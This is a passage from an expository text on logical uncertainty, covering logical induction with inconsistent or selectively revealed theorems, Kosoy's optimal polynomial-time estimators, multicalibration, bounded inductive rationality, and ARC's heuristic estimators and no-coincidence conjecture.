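The existence theorem doesn't require the knowledge base to be consistent, but the guarantee is empty if it isn't. Suppose that on day 1,000 the list includes both φ and "not φ". No possible world agrees with the list from then on. Exploitation requires a trader's net worth to grow without limit in worlds that are still possible. Only the first 999 days count, and a trader can make only a finite amount in that time. No trader can exploit the market, so any prices satisfy the criterion, including 50 cents for every sentence.

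The prices before day 1,000 have no guarantee either, since the criterion never constrains a finite number of days. A single pair of conflicting entries in a database of a million correct theorems removes the guarantees as completely as a database full of nonsense would.

Conditioning on a sentence that the theory refutes has the same effect. If someone conditions an inductor for PA on 1 + 1 = 3, the result is technically a logical inductor, but for a contradictory theory. Its probabilities for what would follow if 1 + 1 were 3 could be anything.

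Garrabrant and colleagues say the closest work to theirs is perhaps that of Matthias Thimm and others on reasoning with inconsistent knowledge bases. They compare this task to finding approximately coherent probabilities. In both cases a reasoner has to get useful results from claims that can't all be right. But in logical induction the conflicting claims are the predictor's own prices, which traders gradually correct, while nothing corrects the knowledge base.

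It might help to record doubtful claims as reports, such as "the database contains a proof of φ". Such a report can be true even if the proof has a mistake, so two reports can be consistent even when the claims they report contradict each other. The inductor could then learn how reliable the reports are, if its knowledge base eventually settled enough of the claims in some other way.

### Choosing which theorems to reveal

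A knowledge base can also mislead when everything in it is true, because someone may have chosen the order of the facts. Demski's post *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a reasoner that uses a computable probability distribution, obeys the laws of probability for "and", "or" and "not", and updates by Bayes' theorem on each theorem it sees. A "troll" who chooses which theorems to show it can make the reasoner's probability for an unsettled sentence φ as low or as high as the troll likes, without ever lying.

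The simplest version of the proof is mainly due to Garrabrant:

1. Some theorem ψ has a probability of at most 1/2 given φ. Otherwise, every theorem would have a probability above 1/2 given φ and every refutable sentence would have one below 1/2, so a program could use these probabilities to tell them apart. No program can do that for PA.
2. The troll finds such a theorem and shows the reasoner "φ implies ψ". This is also a theorem, because ψ is.
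3. The reasoner rules out the cases in which φ is true and ψ is false, which make up at least half of φ's probability. It doesn't rule out any cases in which φ is false. The odds of φ therefore fall by at least half.

If φ starts at 50% and ψ has a probability of exactly 1/2 given φ, the probability of φ falls to 33%. After ten such steps it is about 0.1%. To raise it again, the troll applies the same method to "not φ". If φ is undecidable and the reasoner never gives probability 0 to anything that PA can't refute, the troll can drive the probability up and down forever.

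A similar thing can happen to mathematicians. The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. Demski suggests that learning this may reduce someone's belief in the axiom. A troll would look for many surprising consequences like this one and hide any consequences that make the axiom look better.

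Demski had proposed that a reasoner should update on the fact that a sentence is provable, instead of on the sentence itself. The post shows that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too. One response from a discussion at MIRI was that the reasoner ignores where its information comes from. If someone hands you only red balls from a ball pit, you shouldn't conclude that most of the balls are red.

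*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Eisenstat's solution, which includes a model of how the reasoner comes to see each sentence. The model gives every sentence a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and draws sentences at random according to these weights. It rejects any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". The reasoner treats the resulting sequence as the order in which it will learn facts. When it sees a theorem, it updates on the theorem being the next sentence in the sequence, not just on the theorem being true.

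While φ is unsettled, it could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability can't fall below its weight. Its probability also can't rise above 1 minus the weight of "not φ". For example, if φ has a weight of 2% and "not φ" has a weight of 1%, φ's probability stays between 2% and 99% whichever theorems are chosen.

The probabilities also converge. Suppose φ is never settled and has a weight of 1%. We can choose a finite group of sentences that includes φ and leaves a total weight of only 0.01% for all the others. There are only finitely many ways to assign true or false to the sentences in the group, so after some day the revealed theorems will rule out no more of these assignments. From then on, only sentences drawn from outside the group can change the probability of φ, and φ is at least 100 times as likely to be drawn before any of them. The probability of φ can therefore change by only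 about one percentage point. We can make the remaining change as small as we like by choosing a larger group.

The limit depends on which sentences the reasoner eventually receives, not on their order. If it receives every theorem of PA, the limiting probabilities are coherent over PA. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that the order won't affect the limit, so two inductors that receive the same theorems in different orders may forever assign different probabilities to an undecidable sentence.

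A comment under *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* objects that Eisenstat's reasoner can still be trolled in a weaker sense. The weights add up to 1, so fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. For nearly all sentences, the bounds therefore allow the probability to swing between 1% and 99%. Convergence means that each sentence can go through only finitely many of these swings, but it sets no useful limit on the number.

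A logical inductor's prices also converge whatever order the theorems come in. They converge even if the troll is a program that reads each day's prices before choosing the next theorem, because the troll and the market together produce a computable knowledge base. But the published algorithm's limit on profits allows many price swings. With a budget of $1, the tenth trader can make up to $6,144, or 20 cents on each of about 30,000 swings.

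A troll can also withhold theorems. If it eventually reveals a proof, the theorem's probability tends to 1, but anyone who has to act before then may rely on a badly wrong probability. If it never reveals the theorem or anything that settles it, the probability tends to a limit below 1. Demski was less worried about malicious trolls than about reasoners that mislead themselves by how they choose which proofs to look for next.

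## What can be guaranteed on a fixed computing budget?

A logical inductor's guarantees hold in the long run, and no program can calculate for every theorem how long the inductor must run before they apply. Someone with an hour of computer time needs a limit on the error of the answer they can get in that hour, and a rule for choosing which calculations to run. Several theories provide part of this, but each lacks something that logical induction offers.

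*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet on a licence plate. A car passes with the number 7614829, and a friend who is only guessing offers you ten-to-one odds that the number is composite. About 6.3% of numbers of this size are prime. You check that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, and each failed division by a prime p multiplies the chance that it is prime by p/(p − 1). That gives 6.3% × 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, or about 24%. (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%.) At ten to one, betting that the number is prime breaks even at a 9% chance, so the bet is worth taking.

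An answer of 24% is reasonable if you have ten seconds but poor if you have ten minutes, because you could use the extra time to try more divisors. Dividing by 7, 11 and 13 as well would raise the probability that the number is prime to about 33%, and trying every prime below 271 would raise it to about 63%. Dividing by 271 would then reduce it to 0, because the number is 271 × 28,099.

You can settle this bet within a time you know in advance. Kosoy contrasts it with a bet that no odd perfect number exists, which might stay open forever. Kosoy finds it much less clear that such a claim has a meaningful probability. The theory therefore leaves formal logic aside and deals with large collections of questions with definite answers.

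### Why the steps have to be counted

Scott Aaronson argued that we need complexity theory even to say what a person knows. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1. People say they know this number but not the next prime after it, although a simple procedure would find either. The difference is that a program can write out the known prime in about as many steps as there are digits, while nobody has a comparably fast method that provably finds the next one.

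Computability is too weak a standard to draw this distinction. Mercier and colleagues, who treat it as the ideal, consider restricting Gaifman and Snir's probabilities to sentences in which "for every" and "there is" range only over numbers below a stated limit. They reject this restriction as too severe, although computable probabilities exist for these sentences. The restriction wouldn't help someone with limited time either. "This program prints 0 within 10^100 steps" is a sentence of this kind, and its probability is 1 or 0, but in general the only known way to find out which is to run the program. Mercier and colleagues' 2026 results don't address the resources a computation would need.

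The choice of time limit also affects what counts as uncertain. Kosoy points out that a number can be tested for primality in polynomial time, so a theory based on polynomial time would count the answer to the licence plate question as known. Formalising that example would require a stricter limit, such as the class NC of problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly.

### The best estimate in polynomial time

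Kosoy describes a collection of questions by a sequence of probability distributions D₁, D₂, D₃, ..., where Dₖ produces random questions of size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. An estimator P is a program that returns a probability P(x) in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time estimator Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

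where the averages are over questions from Dₖ. The allowance ε(k) may depend on Q, but it must become small as k grows. In the strictest version it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k², and every other such power.

A time limit works here much like missing information in ordinary probability. Suppose someone picks a number from 0 to 99 at random and tells you only that it ends in 3. Seven of the ten such numbers are prime, so your best estimate of the chance that it is prime is 70%, and no rule that uses only the last digit has a lower average squared error. Kosoy applies the same standard to rules that run in polynomial time instead of rules that use only the last digit.

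Sometimes the optimal estimate is simple. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers rely on such functions, although nobody has proved they exist. Suppose h is a one-way function that gives every input a different output. Someone picks two random strings x and y of k bits, shows you h(x) and y, and asks whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd. Kosoy shows that always answering 50% is optimal. An estimator with a squared error noticeably below 0.25 would let you guess the answer noticeably more than half the time, and by a standard theorem, you could use such guesses to reverse h.

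### From squared error to calibration

An estimator is optimal, roughly, when its errors are uncorrelated with everything that a fast program can calculate. Let S be a fast test that returns a number between −1 and 1 for each question, and let c be the average of (P − f) × S. A rival can run both programs and answer P − cS. Its average squared error is

average of (P − f)² − 2c² + c² × average of S²,

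which is lower than P's by at least c². If c is 0.1, for example, the rival improves on P by at least 0.01. Since P is optimal, c² can't exceed the allowance ε, so c lies between −√ε and √ε. The rival does need to know roughly how large c is at each size k. Kosoy has it use a power of two, so that a very short piece of extra information is enough.

The reverse also holds. The average squared error of any rival Q equals

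average of (P − f)² + average of (Q − P)² + 2 × average of (Q − P)(P − f).

Q − P is a fast test, so if P's errors are uncorrelated with all such tests, the last term is close to zero. The middle term can't be negative, so Q can't do noticeably better than P, and no square root appears in this direction.

Calibration follows when the test picks out a band of probabilities. Suppose P gives a share α of the questions probabilities between a and b, and these are too high by g on average. A rival that subtracts g from them lowers the squared error by αg². This can't exceed ε, so g is at most √(ε/α), and the same bound holds for probabilities that are too low. If ε is 0.0001 and a quarter of the questions fall in the band, the fraction of true answers among them lies between a and b, give or take 2 percentage points. If only 1% do, the margin is 10 points.

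This band can have sharp edges because Kosoy's questions are fixed before anyone chooses an estimator. The calibration theorem for logical inductors needs bands with soft edges because it also covers sentences about the market's own prices. Suppose each of Kosoy's questions is whether a particular program P assigns that same question a probability below 50%. Another estimator can run P and answer every question correctly, so a good estimator exists even though P is a bad one for those questions.

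Optimal estimators obey versions of the usual laws of probability. If two claims can't both be true, adding their estimates gives a good estimate for "one or the other". Dividing one estimate by another gives a conditional probability. Any two optimal estimators for the same questions also nearly agree on average, because their difference is a fast test that both must pass.

Kosoy also obtains sensible answers about some impossible cases. If it is hard to tell whether x belongs to a set M, optimal estimators agree, on average, on the probability of a claim about x given that x is in M, even when x is not in M. It is unclear whether logical inductors can do anything similar.

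### When such an estimator exists

Kosoy proves that every problem of this kind has an optimal estimator if the estimator can use advice, extra information that depends on the size of the question and the time available but not on the question itself. In the proof, the advice is the best short program for the job. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find this program, and for some problems no algorithm can find it. Where the advice is computable, Kosoy suggests thinking of it as the result of a slow calculation done beforehand.

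Another theorem needs no advice if a fast program can produce random questions together with their answers. This is sometimes easy even when the questions are hard. For example, the question could be whether the smaller prime factor of a large number ends in 3. A program can generate the number by multiplying two large random primes and get the answer from those primes, but someone who sees only the product would have to factor it. The answers can be rough estimates, as long as they are right on average.

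With a budget parameter k, and l equal to log₂ k, the estimator works as follows:

1. It generates l⁴ sample questions with answers.
2. It runs every program of up to l bits on all of them, for at most k steps each.
3. It picks the program with the lowest average squared error and runs it on the real question.

This takes about 2k² × l⁴ steps. When l is 20, the estimator tries about 2.1 million programs on 160,000 samples. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second finishes in about a third of a second. The same machine needs about three weeks when l is 30 and almost 200,000 years when l is 40. Forty bits is five characters of text, which is too short for almost any useful program.

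The estimator has an error bound for a stated amount of computation. If the samples are exact, Kosoy's proof shows that its expected squared error is at most about 2/l higher than that of the best program it tried. When l is 20, that margin is 0.1, which is loose, since always answering 50% has a squared error of only 0.25. The bound is also relative, so if none of the short programs predicts well, the estimator won't either.

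The theorem is weaker for a fixed budget, because it compares the estimator with rivals that may use polynomially more time. To allow for this, Kosoy adopts a very lenient definition of a small error. Under this definition, the estimator can be useless for questions of size J at every budget up to 2^((log₂ J)²), which is about 10^30 when J is 1,000. The same is true with any other fixed power in place of the square.

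These estimators also don't provide probabilities for single sentences. Suppose the only question of size k is whether the Ack(k,k)th digit of π is even. One competing estimator always answers yes and another always answers no, so for each k one of them is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both, so its error must become small, which requires its answers to be close to the correct ones. Always answering 50% therefore isn't optimal. If no fast program can find the digits, no optimal estimator exists without advice, though a single bit of advice would be enough to supply the answer. A logical inductor's probabilities for these claims tend to 50% if the digits are pseudorandom. Kosoy's theory drops the requirement to assign a probability to every sentence, and in exchange it provides guarantees about how well an estimator does on average over many questions.

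### Passing a stated list of tests

An optimal estimator must pass every polynomial-time test. Machine learning researchers often require a predictor to pass only a stated list of tests, which they can check on a finite sample. In multicalibration, the predictor must be calibrated within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. For predictions about whether numbers are prime, the groups might include numbers that end in 3 and numbers that are one less than a power of two.

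The same arithmetic shows how to build such a predictor. Roth proves that if a model's predictions are too low by Δ on average, adding Δ to every prediction lowers its squared error by exactly Δ². If we correct only a group with bias Δ that makes up a share α of the cases, the overall error falls by αΔ². Suppose we start by predicting 50% everywhere, with an error of 0.25, and correct any bias of at least 10 percentage points that affects at least 5% of the cases. Each correction lowers the error by at least 0.0005, and the error can't fall below zero, so we can make at most 500 corrections, even though correcting one group may bias the predictions for another.

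We also need to know how many samples are enough. If someone shifts a model so that its average prediction matches n random samples, Roth shows that with probability 1 − δ its average over the whole population is off by at most

√(2 ln(2/δ) / n).

The same inequality covers m tests at once, with 2m in place of 2, if the predictor is fixed before sampling. With 100,000 samples and 99% confidence, the limit is about 1 percentage point for one test and about 2 points for a million tests. The 2-point limit is an average over all cases, so if a test picks out a fifth of them, the bias on that fifth could still be 10 points.

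A related requirement, outcome indistinguishability, compares real answers with simulated ones. To simulate an answer, we toss a coin that comes up "yes" with the predicted probability. The predictor passes if no test on the list can tell real answers from simulated ones. Let T(x,1) and T(x,0) be the chances that a test accepts question x with the answer yes and with the answer no. The difference between how often it accepts real answers and how often it accepts simulated ones is

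average of (f(x) − P(x)) × (T(x,1) − T(x,0)).

This is the correlation between the predictor's errors and a test, which also appears in Kosoy's condition. The requirement is stricter if the tests can take the predictions as input, because they can then check calibration too.

We can't apply these sample bounds directly to an open mathematical question. They assume that future questions come from the same source as the samples, but the samples can only include questions that someone has already settled, and open questions tend to be harder. The bounds also concern averages. A question that makes up a millionth of the population can get the worst possible probability while changing any average by at most a millionth. For a single conjecture such as the Riemann hypothesis, we also face the reference-class problem again, because it's unclear which population of questions the conjecture belongs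 to.

Multicalibration also drops the requirement to find patterns that nobody thought of in advance. A predictor can pass all the chosen tests and still miss an obvious pattern that none of them covers.

### Deciding what to calculate

None of these guarantees is a rule for choosing which calculation to run next. The licence plate example shows what such a rule might look like. Suppose you win 10 dollars if the number is prime and lose 1 dollar if it isn't. After ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors, you would take the bet. Dividing by 7 would change your decision only if 7 is a factor, which has probability 1/7 and would save you a dollar, so the division is worth about 14 cents. If 7 isn't a factor, dividing by 11 is worth about 9 cents, and dividing by a later prime p is worth about 1/p dollars.

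If you value the effort of each division at one cent, you should stop after 97. You then take the bet and lose, because the smallest factor is 271. Stopping was still the right decision, because the extra divisions were worth less on average than the effort they would have taken.

This is one way to allow for Savage's cost of thinking, but it requires knowing, before you run a calculation, the probability that it will change your mind. For division by p, that probability is 1/p. For most calculations nobody knows it, so estimating it is another problem of logical uncertainty. Making the estimate also takes time, and you would have to decide whether it is worth that time.

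Stuart Russell and colleagues avoid this regress by leaving the problem to the designer. They call a program boundedly optimal if it does best among all the programs in some bounded set, such as those that a given machine can run. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object that such programs are generally hard to design. They also claim, without proof, that no theory could tell us how best to use, say, ten hours on a particular computer to solve any given problem. Their more modest goal is to describe an agent that learns from making many decisions.

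### Learning which promises to trust

In their theory, an agent faces a new set of options each day, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. For example, the reward for one option might be the 10^100th binary digit of π, and the reward for the other 0.6. If nobody can predict the digit better than chance, a sensible person takes the 0.6.

The agent learns from a list of hypotheses. Each is a program that recommends an option every day and predicts the reward, and Oesterheld and colleagues call this prediction its promise. The agent also estimates the reward for its own choice. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

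1. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on infinitely many days, the agent has tested it by following its recommendations, and on those tests the rewards have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit as the agent keeps rejecting it.

An auction produces such an agent. Every hypothesis starts with no money, and the ith one on the list receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) on day n. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much therefore runs out of money and has to wait for more allowance.

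The auction limits the agent's total overestimation up to any given day. No hypothesis can go into debt, so total winning bids can exceed total rewards by at most the total allowance so far. After 10,000 decisions, this allowance is about 16.1, so the agent's average estimate exceeds its average reward by at most about 0.0016.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a fast program can always identify an option with a reward of at least L, the agent's average reward is at least L in the long run. This is because a hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of L never loses money. Once it has at least 1, it can always afford its bid, so the agent's estimate never falls below L again. A similar theorem covers rewards that are pseudorandom with a known average. If the binary digits of π are unpredictable, the agent learns to bet on a digit when the alternative's reward is less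 than 0.5 and to take the alternative when its reward is more than 0.5.

The wait depends heavily on the hypothesis's place on the list. With the allowances above, the second hypothesis is sure to have 1 by day 31, the third by day 4,550, the fourth by about day 5 million, and the fifth by about day 40 billion. The version a program can run takes even longer, because it gives a hypothesis no allowance until the day number exceeds the hypothesis's place on the list. So the theory provides a bound at a stated time, but the bound is useful only if someone has put a good hypothesis near the top.

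The auction takes far less computation than a logical inductor's search for prices. If each hypothesis takes about g(t) steps on day t, the agent needs slightly more, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The extra time is necessary, just as a logical inductor needs more time than its traders. Without it, a hypothesis could run the agent's program and promise a reward of 1 for an option the agent won't choose, so the agent would never test that promise.

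The agent can also handle options whose value depends on its own choice. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent can't know the value of both options and always choose the better one, because whichever it chooses, the other is better. A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids this problem because it only has to estimate the reward for the option it takes, and it learns to take the 0.5 almost every time.

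The theory gains these advantages by dropping coherence. The agent gives one estimate a day and assigns no probabilities to related claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the criterion can be changed to imply the logical relations that logical inductors learn.

The theory can cover some choices about what to compute. MIRI's example of quicksort and mergesort can be treated as a choice between two options, with a higher reward for finishing sooner. If a fast program can look at the data, choose a method and name a reward that this method is sure to earn, the agent eventually does at least as well on average. However, the agent has to face the choice many times, so this doesn't help someone who has one hour to spend on one problem. The rewards also don't account for the time the agent spends choosing, although it has to run all the active hypotheses every day before it sorts anything.

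## Can heuristic arguments give better estimates?

Someone with one hour for one problem can estimate the answer from the problem's structure, without waiting to build up a track record. Mathematicians often do this with questions they can't settle by proof. They treat quantities as independent until they notice a relation between them, then correct the estimate.

Suppose we want to know what fraction of the true/false assignments to x, y and z make the formula "(x or y) and (not-x or z)" true. Each clause in brackets is false only when both of its parts are false, so each is true for 3/4 of assignments. If the clauses were independent, both would be true for 3/4 × 3/4, or 9/16, of assignments. But the first clause can fail only when x is false, and the second only when x is true, so they never fail together. Each fails for 1/4 of assignments, so the formula is false for 1/2 of them and true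 for the other 1/2.

This formula has only eight assignments, so we could check them all. A formula with 300 variables has about 10^90, which is too many to check, but we can still quickly multiply the clauses' probabilities and correct for a few relations.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) gave this starting assumption its name in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If we have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how A and B are related, we multiply the estimates to estimate the probability that both hold. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in essentially this form in 2012. They aim to find exact rules for it, as logicians did for proof.

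### Twin primes and sums of cubes

By the prime number theorem, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)², so we expect about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This number grows without limit as N increases. If we also treat the pairs as independent of each other, there are infinitely many twin primes with probability 1.

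The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, also with probability 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. For twin primes, divisibility has a milder effect:

| Prime p | Chance that p divides neither number, if independent | True chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 0.75 |
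| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 0.94 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 0.97 |

The corrections for all primes multiply to about 1.32. The corrected estimate is 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. If pairs turned up at random at this rate, a stretch of 100 numbers would contain four or more about 7% of the time, so the surplus is no reason to suspect a further relation. The estimate allows for this kind of luck, but not for a relation that nobody has noticed. Christiano and colleagues stress that a heuristic probability of 1 can still be wrong.

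For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, assuming independence gives an estimate of about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and infinitely many in total. A search up to a million finds none, which has a probability of about 5% if the estimate is right. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. For fourth powers, Christiano and colleagues start with an estimate of 2.8%, and the corrections they consider only change it to between 1.4% and 2.3%.

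The method also works for programs. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Nobody can check whether any 256-bit input produces 256 zeros. If we treat each of the 2^256 inputs as an independent try with a 1 in 2^256 chance, the probability that at least one produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

### Heuristic estimators

Christiano and colleagues want a program that evaluates arguments like the ones above, much as a proof verifier checks proofs. This program, called a heuristic estimator, takes a mathematical quantity and a set of formally written arguments and efficiently returns a best estimate. For a claim, the quantity is its truth value, so the estimate is a probability. The estimator must give an answer even when it has no arguments, and it must be able to combine several, because a new argument can undermine an old one, whereas a single proof is enough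 to establish a claim.

They ask for six properties:

1. The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear. Given the same arguments, the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. The estimator respects proofs. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
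4. An irrelevant argument doesn't change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change it either.
6. If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "no reason" exactly. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and the ones they examined fail in different ways.

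One candidate estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 and we can't prove anything else about them. The product AB is 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2, although treating A and B as independent would give 1/4. The estimator also gives 1/2 to A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products always add up to 1, but their estimates add up to 2, so the estimator isn't linear.

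Another candidate works through a logical circuit and treats the inputs of every gate as independent. It gives 9/16 for the formula with two clauses and cannot incorporate the correction. It even gives "x and not-x" a probability of 1/4. In the paper's example, two AND gates each output 1 with probability 3/8, and the circuit outputs 1 when exactly one of them does. The estimator returns 30/64, or 47%, but the true probability is 25% because the gates share an input.

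The most promising candidate is cumulant propagation, which tracks some of the relations between quantities. It applies to circuits that add and multiply numbers, with inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If z is such an input, treating z as independent of itself gives z² an average of 0 × 0 = 0, but the true average is 1. The missing 1 is the covariance of z with itself, where the covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Cumulants extend covariance to larger groups of quantities, by measuring the part of a group's relation that its smaller subgroups don't account for. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the estimator assumes that all the others are zero.

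This estimator has every property except respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and we know that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If the estimator isn't tracking the covariance of X and Z, it assumes 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2,

although a square can't be negative. Raising the estimate to 0 breaks linearity, because the estimates of the separate terms still add up to −1.2. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, which gives 0.42. We can fill in all missing covariances sensibly in polynomial time, but Christiano and colleagues don't know how to do the same for larger groups without an exponential slowdown.

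It is therefore possible that no efficient estimator has all the properties. Neyman explored linearity and respect for proofs in logical circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) develops a different requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. This resembles the condition on Kosoy's optimal estimators. Christiano and colleagues respond to the worry mostly by hoping that better rules exist. They say that if nobody can improve on estimates like the 0 in this example, some of their optimism was misplaced.

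### Arguments chosen to mislead

Even a valid proof can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and we first estimate their sum as 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

Someone who chooses the arguments can make an estimate far less accurate. Suppose a program produces 10,000 values of 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. Their sum is probably within a few hundred of 0. A person who truthfully reveals only the values that are 1 can raise the estimate to about 5,000.

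An opponent who argues the other side doesn't always fix this. Suppose a third of the values are 2 and the rest are −1, so they sum to zero. If two debaters take turns revealing one value each, every round adds 2 and subtracts 1, and after 1,000 rounds the estimate is 1,000 too high. Proving a bound on the quantity doesn't always fix the problem either. Christiano and colleagues construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, and show that selected arguments can push a reasonable estimate of it back and forth between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

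They reply that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has selected the arguments, and that the problem seems to affect only badly behaved quantities. They say that if it affected ordinary quantities too, it would call the whole project into question. To correct for selection, a reasoner needs beliefs about how it came to see each argument. Eisenstat's untrollable reasoner models how it comes to see theorems, but a heuristic estimator receives only the arguments.

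### Reasons and track records

A logical inductor's price for the twin prime conjecture would come to reflect the argument from independence only after such arguments had predicted well in other cases. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests logical induction for an agent that does not yet have a proof of what an unfamiliar program will do but needs some degree of confidence about it. The inductor's price can express that confidence, but it results from balancing many traders' bets and comes with no argument for why the program should behave that way.

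A heuristic estimator, by contrast, derives its estimates from stated arguments, so readers can see which assumptions to dispute. However, Christiano and colleagues don't require those estimates to be calibrated.

Inductive reasoning here means reasoning from a track record, and deductive reasoning means reasoning from a quantity's definition. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher there, illustrates the difference with the fraction of numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) that have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 random numbers and find that 480 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 48%. A deductive estimator that starts from 50% would predict 500, so it lowers its estimated total by 20 out of about a billion, which gives 49.999998%. It corrects only for the numbers checked because it does not assume that the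 others resemble them, even if the checked numbers were chosen at random.

Deductive estimation can be far more accurate than sampling. If the numbers behave like independent coin tosses, the deductive estimate is typically off by about 0.0015 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 is typically off by 1.6 points, and matching the deductive estimate would take a sample of about a billion. If the numbers instead have a strong bias and the estimator hasn't been given an explanation of it, the deductive estimate stays wrong, while sampling soon reveals the bias. Deductive estimation is therefore a good general method only if every such bias has an explanation that could be given to the estimator.

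### The no-coincidence conjecture

Mathematicians believe that every digit is equally common in π, although nobody has proved it. If 11% of the digits were 3s, that would be an outrageous coincidence. Timothy Gowers proposes that outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns his proposal into a precise conjecture about circuits.

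A circuit is reversible if each of its gates turns different inputs into different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

1. For every C with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept.
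2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

Property P would be an extremely unlikely coincidence if random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles of their inputs, as cryptographers conjecture. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of none is about 1 in 10^445.

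Some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture implies that for every circuit with the property, some short string lets V tell it apart from most random circuits. The string must be short because a list of all the relevant outputs would establish the property for any such circuit without explaining it. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest scoring an explanation by how likely it makes the fact, with a penalty for length.

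V doesn't have to be right every time. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and shuffles the other 2n with no visible pattern. We then expect one case that breaks the property, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37%. V should therefore accept the circuit once the unchanged bits are pointed out, even though most circuits like this don't have the property.

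If V had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Any circuit D with n input bits can be turned into a reversible circuit that reads three n-bit strings x, y and z, leaves them unchanged if D(x) is 1, and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0. This reversible circuit has property P exactly when D never outputs 1. If V made no mistakes, every circuit D that never outputs 1 would therefore have a short proof of that fact.

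An earlier version of the conjecture was about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could meet that version's requirements without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. This doesn't work for property P when n is large, because a random input that ends in n zeros almost never gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

If the conjecture is true, a suitable V would be something like a proof verifier for heuristic arguments. But V might use the advice in a way unrelated to explaining the circuit, so the conjecture's truth wouldn't by itself provide a good estimator. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from ZFC, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a post from March 2025, proves that a slightly weaker form implies arbitrarily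 stronger ones under an additional assumption.

If the conjecture is false, for every fast verifier, either some circuit has this very unlikely property but no short advice that makes the verifier accept it, or advice can make the verifier wrongly accept more than 1% of random circuits. The center says it might then abandon its belief that neural networks are explainable, unless only the conjecture's wording was at fault. Its researchers want to explain why a trained network performs so much better than a random one, and they assume that such a surprising fact has a reason in the network's structure.

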